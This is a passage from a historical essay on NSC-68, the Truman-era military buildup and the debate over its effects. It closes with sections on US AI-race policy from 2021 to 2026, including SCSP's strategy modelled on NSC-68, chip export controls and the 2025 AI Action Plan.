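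The second admission was that the planned forces "will not be adequate to defeat the probable enemy" unless the United States and its allies mobilized fully. The buildup would provide an initial defense and time to raise a larger army, but not the ability to win a major war with the planned forces alone. The drafters also conceded that the programs fell short of NSC-68 itself if that paper meant that the United States should be able to defeat a Soviet-backed attack anywhere without going to war with the Soviet Union. Even at $63.4 billion a year, the country would not have had superior strength in every place NSC-68 proposed to defend. Nobody revised the goal, although a more modest reading of it would have cost less.

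On 30 September Truman approved the conclusions of NSC-68 as policy for "the next four or five years". He put off a decision on the programs and their cost, and asked for a revision by mid-November. American forces had landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon on 15 September, and the North Korean army was collapsing. NSC-68/1 stated that the fighting might end soon, but that this would not appreciably change the estimates.

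### China's intervention and the national emergency

The November deadline was missed because the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs' planners could not agree on the military costs. Late that month China, already in the war, launched a massive attack that drove American and allied armies back from the Yalu River on the Chinese border. On 1 December Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion for defense, more than the military budget he had proposed in January.

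The revised paper, NSC-68/3, followed on 8 December. It had a five-year cost table, but the row for the American armed forces was blank, with a note that the Defense Department would supply the figures. George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson as secretary of defense in September, sent a description of the military programs on 14 December, still without new cost estimates. Truman approved the paper that day, and it became NSC-68/4. In April he had refused to approve it without knowing what it would cost, but by December an army was in retreat in Korea.

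NSC-68/4 moved the target date for the planned force levels from 1954 to 30 June 1952, on the ground that "the period of greatest danger is directly before us". Truman also told the State and Defense Departments to look for ways to go further and faster. The existing plans of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) still set 1954 as the date for the allies' forces, so American officials were to press for an earlier date there too. On 16 December Truman proclaimed a national emergency and called on farmers, workers and businessmen to make "a mighty production effort".

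### What the country spent and what it bought

Accounts of the buildup often mix plans, appropriations and outlays. An appropriation is Congress's permission to commit money, and outlays are what the Treasury pays out. The gap between the two was very large in 1951 because Congress was approving tanks and aircraft that factories had not yet built. The planned figures in the table below are the expenditures in the August 1950 draft. The appropriations come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which covers only the first three years. The outlays and their rounded share of national output come from the federal government's historical budget tables.

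| Fiscal year | Planned spending, all security programs | Defense appropriations | Defense outlays | Outlays as share of output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950 | – | $14.2 billion | $13.7 billion | 5% |
| 1951 | $25.5 billion | $47.3 billion | $23.6 billion | 7% |
| 1952 | $39.7 billion | $59.9 billion | $46.1 billion | 13% |
| 1953 | $44.6 billion | – | $52.8 billion | 14% |
| 1954 | $41.0 billion | – | $49.3 billion | 13% |

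Appropriations more than tripled in one year, while outlays took two years to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the jump exceeded anything Nitze's group had imagined, which is true of appropriations in fiscal 1952. But outlays peaked at $52.8 billion, only slightly above the group's informal upper figure of $50 billion, and averaged about $43 billion from 1951 to 1954. Nitze's guess of $40 billion was close to that average, although the spending included a war he had not budgeted for.

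Keyserling examined the economics again in a memorandum attached to NSC-68/3. He expected spending on all security programs to reach an annual rate of about $70 billion in the first half of 1952, or about 25 percent of national output, compared with 42 percent at the peak of the Second World War. Military production would take 15 to 20 percent of the steel supply, down from well over half during that war. Production of cars and other metal consumer goods would have to fall by 60 percent or more from the 1950 level, and housing construction by more than a third. Even so, total consumption in 1952 would be within 10 percent of the 1950 level and more than 50 percent above the 1939 level.

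Keyserling's argument depended on economic growth. If people worked longer hours, more of them took jobs and industry built new plants, the country could maintain the planned forces indefinitely and still bring consumption back above its 1950 level within a few years. He placed the programs about halfway between "business as usual" and a really large effort, but added that an economist could not judge whether the forces were adequate. His memorandum therefore answered the fear that rearmament would ruin the country, but it gave no reason to think the country needed to spend so much.

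Events mostly supported him, though defense outlays never rose above 14 percent of output, so the test was easier than the one he had described. Keyserling had warned of a deficit of more than $30 billion a year under existing and pending tax laws. Congress raised taxes three times in 1950 and 1951, and the budget ran a surplus of $6.1 billion in fiscal 1951, followed by deficits of $1.5 billion and $6.5 billion in the next two years. Nitze complained in 1993 that the administration's heavy deficit spending had caused lasting inflation. The budget figures contradict his claim about deficits, at least for the war years.

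By Nitze's account, most of the increase went to larger and better-trained conventional forces. The war also changed the Joint Chiefs' goals for the buildup. A wing, the Air Force's main combat unit, consists of several squadrons.

| | In service, June 1950 | Goal for 1954, set 3 July 1950 | Goal for June 1951, set 22 September 1950 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Army divisions | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Major warships | 238 | 324 | 322 |
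| Air Force wings | 48 | 69 | 70 |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff history describes the July goals as the last ones unaffected by the war. The September goals for the Navy and the Air Force were almost the same as July's, but were to be met three years sooner. Only the Army's goal grew much. The Army grew from 600,000 soldiers in June 1950 to 1.5 million in June 1953, according to *The Post-Korean Army*, a chapter of an Army history.

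Air power and atomic weapons grew as well. Of the $10.5 billion that Truman requested in July 1950, $3.3 billion was for aircraft, more than for armor, artillery, electronics and other major equipment combined. The government later adopted a plan for 95 air wings by mid-1952, expanded the bomber force and built the largest nuclear weapons plants yet. The stockpile of atomic bombs roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 1953. Nitze's group had wanted the country to depend less on atomic weapons. In one sense it did, because it now had other forces to use, but it also bought far more atomic weapons.

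Allies received a large share of the rest. NSC-68/3 planned $8.7 billion in foreign military and economic aid for fiscal 1951 and more than $10 billion in each of the next two years. Perhaps three-quarters of the military aid would be American-made arms. The money helped turn the North Atlantic Treaty, a promise of mutual defense, into an organization with forces and a joint command under Eisenhower. Washington also began to press for a German contribution to European defense, five years after disarming the country. NSC-68/4 limited aid for poor countries outside the alliance to the most urgent needs because the military programs were using so much of the available resources. The military buildup thus took priority over another of NSC-68's objectives, a successful economic system throughout the free world.

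### The campaign for public support

Nitze's group had planned from the start to win over the public. Robert Lovett, who suggested putting its themes into "Hemingway sentences", thought a country able to sell "every useless article known to man" could sell its own story. Acheson had already begun this public effort in February 1950, when he argued that agreements with the Soviet government were useless unless they registered existing facts (Love, 1950, *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR*). NSC-68 adopted this view of negotiation two months later.

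Edward Barrett, the assistant secretary of state for public affairs, was responsible for turning such ideas into a campaign. He had directed overseas operations for the wartime Office of War Information and then been editorial director of *Newsweek*, according to the Truman Library's *Edward W. Barrett Oral History Interview*. Loayza, of Minnesota State University, Mankato, presents a memorandum in which Barrett advised Acheson on how the public might receive NSC-68. Barrett thought the government could alert people to the danger fairly quickly but needed to have concrete measures ready when it did. He expected strong opposition among informed people to a huge arms race. He also doubted that Americans would keep up the effort without continuing crises, a few months before the Korean War began.

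The administration made less use of the crisis than these plans suggest. Casey (2005), in *White House publicity operations during the Korean War*, finds that Truman declined to speak publicly at key moments, often used milder language than he had earlier in the Cold War, and avoided creating new bodies to coordinate the official message. A president fighting a limited war has good reason for restraint, because alarming speeches can lead the public to demand a wider war. But Casey concludes that the restraint made the policy harder to explain and contributed to the war's unpopularity. When Truman approved NSC-68 in September, he also ordered officials not to discuss the program or quote figures in public until he chose the time.

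By 5 December Barrett was warning Acheson that Americans were coming to see their leaders in Washington as "utterly confused and sterile". Truman then became much more outspoken. He met congressional leaders of both parties on 13 December and two days later told a radio and television audience that their homes, their nation and everything they believed in were in great danger. Drew notes that the speech relied heavily on NSC-68's language. The emergency proclamation of 16 December blamed "communist imperialism" for seeking world conquest but never named the Soviet Union, so some of the caution Casey describes remained.

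Private citizens made the case more bluntly. In December 1950 James Conant, the president of Harvard, announced the Committee on the Present Danger with Vannevar Bush, who had organized wartime science, and Tracy Voorhees, a former under secretary of the Army. Nitze's group had consulted Conant on NSC-68. The committee campaigned for universal military service and for sending American divisions to Europe. Congress extended the draft in 1951 but never put universal service into effect. That April the Senate approved four more divisions for Europe, after a long debate in which Taft and other Republicans challenged Truman's right to send troops there without congressional approval. The Senate also asked Truman to consult Congress before sending any more.

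### Whether the paper or the war caused the buildup

The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), a foreign-policy group, calls NSC-68 the "intellectual foundation" of the American response in Korea and of the military buildup that followed. The order of events suggests that the paper does not deserve the main credit. When North Korea invaded the South, Truman had had NSC-68 for more than two months and had not changed his budget plans much. He made his first request for the buildup, $11.7 billion, after the invasion, and Congress passed it a week before he approved the paper's conclusions. The largest of his three requests came after China attacked.

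Ojserkis argues that Truman, rather than his officials, made the decisive choice, between 25 June and 19 September 1950. In his view, the North Korean attack mattered mainly because it changed Truman's estimate of what the Soviet Union might do in central Europe, where it had more conventional forces. This explains why so much of the money went to Europe, and why the Joint Chiefs proposed still larger forces a week after Inchon, when the war seemed nearly over. It also allows NSC-68 some influence, because Truman could have treated Korea as a local war and NSC-68 gave him a reason not to.

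Truman gave conflicting accounts of whether the increase depended on the Korean War. In July 1951 he told Congress that it would have come without the war, "though no doubt in smaller measure". In January 1953 he told a journalist that without the invasion the United States would have "completely disarmed", as it had after the First World War. He made the first statement while defending a request for money. The second was an exaggeration, since his budget for 1951 already had 1.5 million people in uniform. The first statement fits the planning of May and June 1950 better, because that planning pointed toward a moderate increase. Air & Space Forces Magazine also suggests that Truman would have supported a moderate increase.

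Fordham, in *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998), looks for the cause of the buildup in domestic politics. He combines a statistical analysis of the sources of support for Truman's foreign policy with a history of mid-1949 to early 1951. Business interests that looked abroad already favored the policy. Those more concerned with the home market and the power of organized labor would normally have opposed it. Fordham argues that the administration won them over by giving up much of its domestic program, including national health care, and by accepting a campaign against radicals in the unions and elsewhere.

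Fordham's account fills a gap in the argument that the war alone caused the buildup, because an invasion cannot by itself decide who pays for rearmament. It also helps explain why the opposition to higher spending, which had seemed so strong in May, faded so quickly. However, Truman may have given up less in the bargain than it appears, because his health insurance plan lacked the votes and had stalled in Congress before the invasion. Fordham's account better explains how rearmament kept its support than why it began in the summer of 1950.

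The war alone does not easily explain why military spending stayed high after the fighting ended. The armistice came in July 1953, and outlays fell by only about 7 percent in the following fiscal year. Some of that money paid for weapons ordered during the war, so the small drop does not prove that the government had settled on a permanently larger military. But the planners had written in September 1950 that the end of the Korean fighting would hardly affect their estimates, and for that first year they were right. NSC-68 had too little influence to start the buildup, but it gave officials an argument for continuing it that did not depend on Korea.

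## Whether the paper was right and what the buildup achieved

Officials kept using NSC-68's argument after the fighting in Korea stopped, and historians have debated its merits since the government released the text in 1975. Some of them are arguing about different questions, because a historian can believe that the Soviet threat was real and still think that NSC-68 misjudged its size, or that a huge buildup was the wrong response.

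### The historians' dispute

Samuel Wells argued in "Sounding the Tocsin", a 1979 article in the journal *International Security*, that NSC-68 exaggerated the Soviet threat to alarm officials into acting. Nitze replied in the same journal in 1980. In a 1993 speech that Drew prints, he still called it a misconception that NSC-68 had recommended a sharp departure in policy. He said it reaffirmed NSC 20/4 with two major changes. It called for much more effort, because of events since 1948, and it put more emphasis on American forces and less on economic aid to allies.

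Nitze was mostly right about continuity, but this does not answer Wells's objection. If the main change was in the amount of effort, the case for NSC-68 depends on the size of the threat, which Wells disputed.

John Lewis Gaddis found a different fault in *Strategies of Containment* (1982). Kennan had started with a short list of vital interests and asked what threatened them. NSC-68 started with the threat, so any place the Soviet Union might take became an American interest. Its drafters also thought the economy could pay for much larger forces, so officials did not have to choose between places. The later growth in American commitments fits this criticism. Before Korea, the North Atlantic Treaty was the only American political or military commitment outside the Western Hemisphere. By 1955, according to Bohlen's memoirs, quoted by Ojserkis, the country had about 450 bases in 36 countries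 and pacts with about 20 countries outside Latin America. Bohlen blamed "our overinterpretation of Communism's goal".

Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), treats NSC-68 as less of a turning point. He thinks Truman's officials were already seeking a preponderance of power, and that NSC-68 argued for paying for it. He considers them wise to have rebuilt Western Europe and Japan, and foolish to have attached so much importance to poor countries elsewhere. Marc Trachtenberg, in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1989), took the military balance more seriously than most of the critics. He argued that officials felt weak in 1950, saw their atomic lead as temporary, and became bolder as the new forces arrived. Ernest May's 1993 collection, *American Cold War Strategy*, prints the text with comments by former officials and by scholars from several countries, who still disagreed about it.

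Most of this work appeared before historians could read the Soviet records of how the Korean War began.

### What Stalin told Kim Il Sung

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin for permission to invade the South. Stalin refused, saying that the North's army was not strong enough, that American troops were still in the South and would intervene, and that an attack would break the Soviet-American agreement on the dividing line at the 38th parallel. In September he considered a limited operation to seize the Ongjin peninsula but decided against it because it would start a full war. In October he rebuked his ambassador over North Korean attacks along the border, which he thought could "induce the adversary to launch a big war". This account comes from Weathersby's *Should We Fear This?* (2002), a study of Soviet records released in the 1990s.

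Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, and in April he explained why to Kim in Moscow. The communists had won in China, which could now spare troops for Korea, and Moscow and Beijing had signed an alliance. He also said that, according to information from the United States, "the prevailing mood is not to interfere", and that the Soviet atomic bomb reinforced that mood. Weathersby infers that the information probably came from NSC-48, a secret paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the American defense line. She thinks a Soviet spy in Washington could have obtained it. Stalin still told Kim not to expect Soviet troops, and he made the invasion conditional on Mao's approval.

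Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* says that the invasion vindicated Nitze. The archives support this on one important point. NSC-68 had predicted that Soviet atomic weapons would encourage piecemeal aggression, and Stalin did count the bomb among his reasons for going ahead. He had also said in 1945, in remarks quoted by War on the Rocks, that those who cannot attack should defend themselves, and that "when you accumulate enough power — you should attack". The threat was therefore real in the sense that Stalin would support a war of conquest if he thought it was safe.

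But Stalin spent most of a year refusing, and throughout he worried most about American intervention. In the American RadioWorks interview *Stalin's Fear of America*, Weathersby connects this caution to 1941, when Stalin nearly lost everything in the German invasion. The records fit Bohlen's view of cautious Soviet leaders better than NSC-68's "new fanatic faith".

Stalin's decision on Korea also casts doubt on NSC-68's remedy of overall superiority. In 1950 the United States had a long lead in atomic bombs and economic output, and Stalin knew it was stronger. He approved the invasion because he had come to doubt that the Americans would fight for Korea. He had refused in 1949, partly because American troops were still in the South, but they left that June. Keeping some of them there, or making a clear public commitment, might have prevented the war at a tiny fraction of the cost of the buildup.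 Nitze could have answered that an army of ten divisions could not garrison every exposed country. That is a good argument for a larger army, but not for overall superiority, which the United States arguably already had.

American analysts also misjudged Stalin's intentions after the invasion. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum suggested that Soviet leaders would be justified in running a substantial risk of war during the rest of the year. On 27 August, Stalin wrote under a cover name to Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak leader, that if China also entered the war, the United States would overextend itself and be "incapable of a third world war in the near future" (Stalin, 1950, *Letter from Filipov to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*). This, he wrote, would give the Soviet bloc time to strengthen socialism in Europe.

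Stalin also told Gottwald that he had boycotted the United Nations Security Council partly so that Washington would be free to commit "more foolishness". The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* notes that his absence effectively guaranteed that the Council would authorize intervention. But in April he had wanted a war so quick that the Americans would have no time to react, so he probably had not set a deliberate trap and was presenting a miscalculation to an ally as a plan.

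Stalin's most alarming statement dates from October, when North Korea was close to defeat. Stalin (1950) sent Kim a copy of a letter urging Mao to intervene. In it he argued that the United States was not ready for a big war and that, if war was inevitable, it would be better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan had rearmed. American intelligence officers had attributed much the same reasoning to Moscow in August. But Stalin was trying to persuade the Chinese to do the fighting, and he kept the Soviet army out. Mao's position is harder to establish. According to The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*, he has decided to send troops in the Chinese version of his 2 October message to Stalin, but hesitates in the Russian version.

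### Rearmament in the Soviet bloc

Soviet military spending rose from about $13.4 billion in 1949 to $15.5 billion in 1950 and $20.1 billion in 1951, according to the estimates Ojserkis uses. The last increase, almost 30 percent, was the largest of any year between 1945 and 1970. The Soviet armed forces grew from 2.8 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million by the spring of 1953. Dollar figures for the Soviet budget are rough, since they depend on how analysts value Soviet goods and pay, but the 1949 figure is about 50 percent higher than the $9 billion that NSC-68's percentages imply. NSC-68 therefore did not always overstate the Soviet threat.

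Soviet military spending was already rising before the American buildup, but Ojserkis takes its faster growth in 1951 as a sign that Moscow was reacting to the buildup. Soviet leaders knew about it. American newspapers printed the approximate size and location of American forces, and Donald Maclean, who ran the American desk at the British Foreign Office, was a Soviet spy.

In January 1951, Stalin gave his own reasons to East European party leaders and defense ministers in Moscow. He said the war in Korea would tie the United States down for two or three years, and that they must use the time to build modern armies. When he suggested a wartime strength of 2 million to 2.5 million, his generals said the East Europeans could easily provide 4 million. They settled on 3 million, because Stalin thought a larger force would be poorly equipped. The Romanian notes of the meeting, published as the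 Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Stalin's Conference with East European Delegates* (1951), end with an argument that Nitze could also have made for the American buildup. Stalin said that imperialists were in the habit of attacking weakly armed countries, but "they keep away from well-armed countries".

Historians disagree about what these armies were for. According to the National Security Archive, the Romanian notes suggest that Stalin wanted to deter an American attack, while in an account published by the historian Karel Kaplan, he was preparing to invade Western Europe. Even the Romanian notes leave some doubt, because Stalin wanted the armies ready while the United States was still weak, and he asked for bombers "for the offense". His three-year timetable also matched the period of "maximum danger" in NATO's plans, so both sides were arming toward much the same date, each at least partly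 out of fear of the other.

Research in Stalin's personal papers supports the defensive reading. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* finds that he feared a revived Germany above all and by 1951 saw West German rearmament and NATO as a single danger. He was preparing for a large war but wanted it to start as late as possible. American pressure for a German military contribution, one of the main results of the buildup in Europe, was therefore especially likely to alarm him.

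Still, the American buildup cannot explain all of the Soviet bloc's. The UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a cabinet meeting regarding defence, 25 January 1951* (1951) records that ministers heard the satellite states had increased their defenses by 30 percent since September, so much of that growth must have come before the Moscow conference. It also records a claim that the Soviet Union "had never disarmed after the war", although Soviet forces had shrunk from about 11 million to 2.8 million. And Stalin had approved the invasion of South Korea, which led Truman to rearm. Most likely, Soviet forces were growing moderately before June 1950, the invasion set off the American buildup, and that buildup then made the Soviet one much larger. NSC-68 gave no estimate of how far Soviet forces would grow in response, so it probably overstated how much safety a given amount of money would buy.

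### What the added strength achieved

NSC-68 predicted that superior strength would bring a gradual Soviet retreat and better terms in negotiations. Neither came while Stalin was alive. American defense spending almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953, yet until Stalin's death in March 1953, the Kremlin strongly encouraged the Chinese to keep fighting in Korea. The armistice came four months later, under new Soviet leaders.

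In September 1950 Stalin penciled into a draft for the United Nations a proposal that the great powers cut their armed forces by a third within the year. In March 1952 he proposed a united, neutral Germany. The first offer would have preserved the Soviet advantage in ground troops, and the second may have been only an attempt to stop West Germany from joining the Western alliance, but the Western governments did little to find out. NSC-68 had advised building up military strength first and negotiating later, without saying how much strength would be enough to begin negotiating.

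The evidence from the following years was mixed. Soviet troops left Austria under a treaty in 1955, which looks like the kind of withdrawal NSC-68 sought. In 1956 the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary, and the United States did not intervene, although it had several thousand nuclear weapons. Hungary mattered more to Moscow than to Washington, and the American lead in nuclear weapons did not change that. The first agreement limiting strategic weapons came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so agreement did not require American superiority. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles is a better example for defenders of Nitze's view, because it followed a large American buildup.

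The buildup did most for Western Europe. American divisions there made the promise to defend the region more believable and reassured governments that might otherwise have drifted toward neutrality. It is less clear that they prevented an invasion, because Stalin had not used his army to take West Berlin during the blockade of 1948 and 1949, when Western forces nearby were very weak.

Strength may also have made Washington bolder, as Trachtenberg argues, but the first bold move came too early for the buildup to explain it. Wilson notes that on 29 September 1950, the day before Truman approved NSC-68, Marshall gave General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, permission to advance north of the 38th parallel. The advance was an attempt to take territory back from communism by force, and it ended with China's massive intervention. That November Nitze looked into using atomic bombs in Korea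 and decided that the drawbacks outweighed the advantages. By the spring of 1953 the atomic stockpile was several times larger, and President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers were planning to widen the war if the armistice talks failed, with atomic weapons if necessary. This fits Trachtenberg's argument, but the talks succeeded and the plan was never carried out.

Nitze denied that the country had ever properly tried his remedy. In a memorandum accompanying NSC-141, one of the last strategy papers of the Truman years, he wrote that American programs "have never actually been consistent with our objectives". Defense Department officials had told him repeatedly that they had not designed their program to produce the strength those objectives required. He thought the country had to choose between being "a sort of hedge-hog, unattractive to attack" and doing what was needed to have some chance of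 attaining its goals.

Nitze's complaint is awkward for admirers of NSC-68. If he was right, the superior strength he had asked for did not exist in 1953, so it cannot have kept the peace until then. The defensive "hedgehog" posture seems to have been enough to deter war.

### Eisenhower drops the danger date

Eisenhower did not think anyone could predict the year of an attack. In 1953 he publicly rejected building up to maximum strength by a fixed date, because the country might have to stay armed for decades and would need a level of spending it could keep up. A force that peaks in one year is expensive to replace when its equipment ages, and voters may not agree to fund the replacement.

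NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved on 30 October 1953, turned this view into policy. It defined the problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy or undermining the country's institutions. To save money, it emphasized the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" and said that in a war the United States would regard nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Defense spending fell from $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953 to about $43 billion in 1955, and stayed below $50 billion for the rest of the decade. By 1960 it was about 9 percent of national output, down from 14 percent in 1953.

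Eisenhower kept more of NSC-68 than this suggests, since his budgets were still about three times as large as Truman's before Korea. Besides the date, he gave up the priority on conventional forces. The Army shrank from 1.5 million soldiers to fewer than 900,000, and the nuclear stockpile grew to more than 18,000 weapons by 1960. Nitze had wanted to reduce American dependence on nuclear weapons, and his criticism on this point was strong, because a government with few other forces has to choose between a nuclear threat and doing nothing, as NSC-68 had warned.

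In April 1953, Nitze told the new secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States was the wealthiest society in history and could easily afford a larger defense budget. He was probably right about the economy. Eisenhower's concern was how long the public would support the spending, and the Cold War lasted more than 35 years past the year NSC-68 had called critical.

### The same alarm again

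Similar warnings of a danger date soon followed. In November 1952 Nitze and a colleague, Carlton Savage, wrote that 500 Soviet atomic bombs would destroy the United States' ability to recover, and that the Soviet Union would have enough bombs, and the means to deliver them, "in a few years". They did not say where the estimate came from. Their forecast of the number of bombs was good, since by later estimates the Soviet stockpile passed 500 between 1956 and 1957. They proposed modest measures, a warning system and civil defense for about $250 million a year, but nothing came of the proposal.

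A much larger alarm followed in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The next month, a committee that Eisenhower had appointed to study civil defense delivered the Gaither report, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither. Nitze helped draft the report, which the National Security Archive describes as criticizing Eisenhower's military policies and arguing that a "missile gap" was emerging. The Gaither report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers at their bases, and it proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Eisenhower adopted some of the military measures and rejected most of the rest.

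In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts write a competing assessment of Soviet strategic aims. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, known as Team B, and Nitze was a member. Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet drive for superiority. One of its forecasts was about the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber.

| Alarm | Forecast of Soviet forces | Later count |
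|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, 1950 | 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 | 150 |
| Missile gap, intelligence estimate of August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | About 4 launchers in 1961 |
| Team B, 1976 | 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |

The 1950 forecast was too high by a third, and Team B's was about twice the later count. The 1958 estimate described what the Soviet Union could build. Taken as a prediction, it was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, because Soviet leaders chose not to build many of their clumsy first-generation missiles. Politicians and journalists treated this capacity as a plan, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting about his missiles.

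All three alarms had some basis. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and American bombers were crowded onto too few bases. The useful remedies were to disperse the bombers, keep some of them on alert and put missiles in submarines, which made sense however many missiles the Soviet Union had. Team B also complained reasonably that American estimates in the 1960s had been too low, and the Soviet Union had gone on to build more intercontinental missiles than the United States. But the panel took its suspicion too far. When it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new kind of submarine detector, it suggested that one might be in use without American knowledge, a claim that no evidence could have counted against.

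The claim of a missile gap also had lasting effects after it turned out to be false. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and learned in office that the United States was ahead. His administration still planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead. The Soviet buildup that worried Team B came afterward.

### What the peaceful end of the Cold War can prove

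O'Dowd credits NSC-68 with the strategy under which the United States won the Cold War, and the Vandenberg Coalition writes that the paper reoriented American strategy for a generation. As evidence that the strategy lasted, O'Dowd notes that the defense budget never fell below three times its 1950 level and was 22 times as large by 1989. The second figure is not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose about fivefold over that period, so the real increase was closer to fourfold. Defense spending was between 5 and 6 percent of national output in 1989, compared with 5 percent in 1950.

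Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, without a war between the two alliances. NSC-68 was right that the conflict would last until the Soviet system changed, and that the change would come mostly from inside Soviet society. But Kennan had also predicted that containment would end in the breakup or mellowing of Soviet power, and he thought it would take far less military force than NSC-68 called for. Because Kennan and NSC-68 both predicted this outcome, it can't settle which was right about the force required.

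The causes of the Soviet collapse are also in dispute. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* discusses the argument that Moscow was retreating before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Soviet leaders had already capped the growth of military spending. In 1980 and 1981 they privately gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which they claimed a right to intervene wherever a communist government was in danger. Those who credit American pressure can argue that decades of arms competition had exhausted a weaker economy, while others can argue that central planning was failing anyway. Both were probably true, and nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much each contributed.

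The outcome disproves the claims that war between the two systems was inevitable and that two large nuclear arsenals could not exist side by side for decades without one. NSC-68's warning that such arsenals might incite war depended on the advantage of striking first, which shrank once both countries had missiles in submarines and underground silos.

The Cold War's peaceful end is weak evidence that the policy was safe. During the Cuban crisis, American and Soviet leaders came close to a war that neither wanted. Even if the chance of nuclear war over the whole period had been one in four, peace would still have been the most likely result. *Confronting Another Axis* (2024) warns that American success in earlier global confrontations can encourage wishful thinking, and the same caution applies when survivors judge a strategy by its results. Any account of the Cold War's toll should also include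 the Korean War, which killed millions of people, and the wars in Indochina, where the United States began giving the French large-scale military aid during the buildup.

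## United States policy on the AI race, 2021 to 2026

Some Americans treat NSC-68 as a model. In 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published *Vision for Competitiveness*, a strategy for technological rivalry with China. SCSP is a privately funded policy group in Washington, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The strategy's preface is a short history of NSC-68, in which SCSP writes that NSC-68's "purpose, clarity, and structure" inspired its own paper.

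The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had started with a different model, a 1950s study led by Henry Kissinger that tried to set a national agenda for the early Cold War. In the preface to its first report, in 2022, SCSP praised that study and mentioned "a long history of misguided anxiety in American life" about whether a free society can compete with central planning. NSC-68 is part of that history, since it argued that a democracy could not safely operate on "a narrow margin of strength".

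### What the 2024 strategy took from NSC-68

The chapter headings in SCSP's document closely follow those of NSC-68. Both documents describe the "fundamental purpose" of the United States and the "background of the present world crisis". NSC-68 had a chapter on the fundamental design of the Kremlin, and SCSP's document has an annex on the fundamental designs of Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang, four governments it calls the "Axis of Disruptors". It recommends mobilizing the technological, economic and military strength of the free world, which is close to the buildup that Nitze's group chose.

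SCSP weighed three courses of action to NSC-68's four, leaving out war. The omission is understandable, since few people were proposing an attack on China in 2024, but it also dropped the discussion in which Nitze's group had argued against attacking. SCSP's chapter also has no counterpart to NSC-68's discussion of negotiating with the rival. Its introduction calls constantly testing plans for escalation risks "counterproductive". Nitze, by contrast, had told his colleagues that piling up arms might be "a most dangerous road".

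The two accounts of the enemy also differ. NSC-68 deduced Soviet hostility from a single creed, but SCSP calls its four rivals "less of an ideological bloc and more a marriage of convenience". It therefore has to rely on their actions, such as supplying Russia's war in Ukraine, stealing intellectual property and threatening Taiwan. These are better evidence than a deduction from doctrine because other people can check them. Elsewhere, though, SCSP writes that the technology race "ultimately breaks down across geopolitical and ideological lines", which is hard to reconcile with its description of the four rivals.

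SCSP was more open about money than Nitze's group had been. It asked for federal research spending to rise from 0.73 percent of national output in 2022 to 1 percent by 2030. The difference is about $74 billion a year at the economy's 2023 size. SCSP also gave a deadline, writing that success between 2025 and 2030 was "critical", but it did not base this on a forecast comparable to the CIA's count of Soviet bombs.

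SCSP's account of NSC-68's influence is less reliable. In the preface, SCSP credits NSC-68 with guiding American strategy for the rest of the Cold War and does not mention the Korean War, which did more to start the military buildup. A policy group has an obvious reason to believe that a clear enough paper can change government policy, but NSC-68 is a poor example of a paper that did so.

### The Commission and the first chip controls

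SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Schmidt also chaired. The Commission operated from 2018 to 2021. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, summarizes the Commission's 2021 report in its history of the lobbying, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The commissioners warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition in AI. They asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

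The report appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, so its description of the technology is now out of date, but its effect on policy lasted longer. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jason Matheny, one of the officials involved, had served on the Commission.

After ChatGPT came out that November, some officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. They thought it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it could gain a dominance its rivals could not undo. Transformer traces the administration's China strategy to this idea. If the idea is right, even a short lead could be decisive, and denying China chips is worth a large commercial loss.

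In its last days the Biden administration also wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration still described AI as a race but had a different idea of how to win it. It rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation" (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

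### "Winning the Race"

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Its first sentence states that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". At the launch, Trump said that America had started the race and would win it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) press release.

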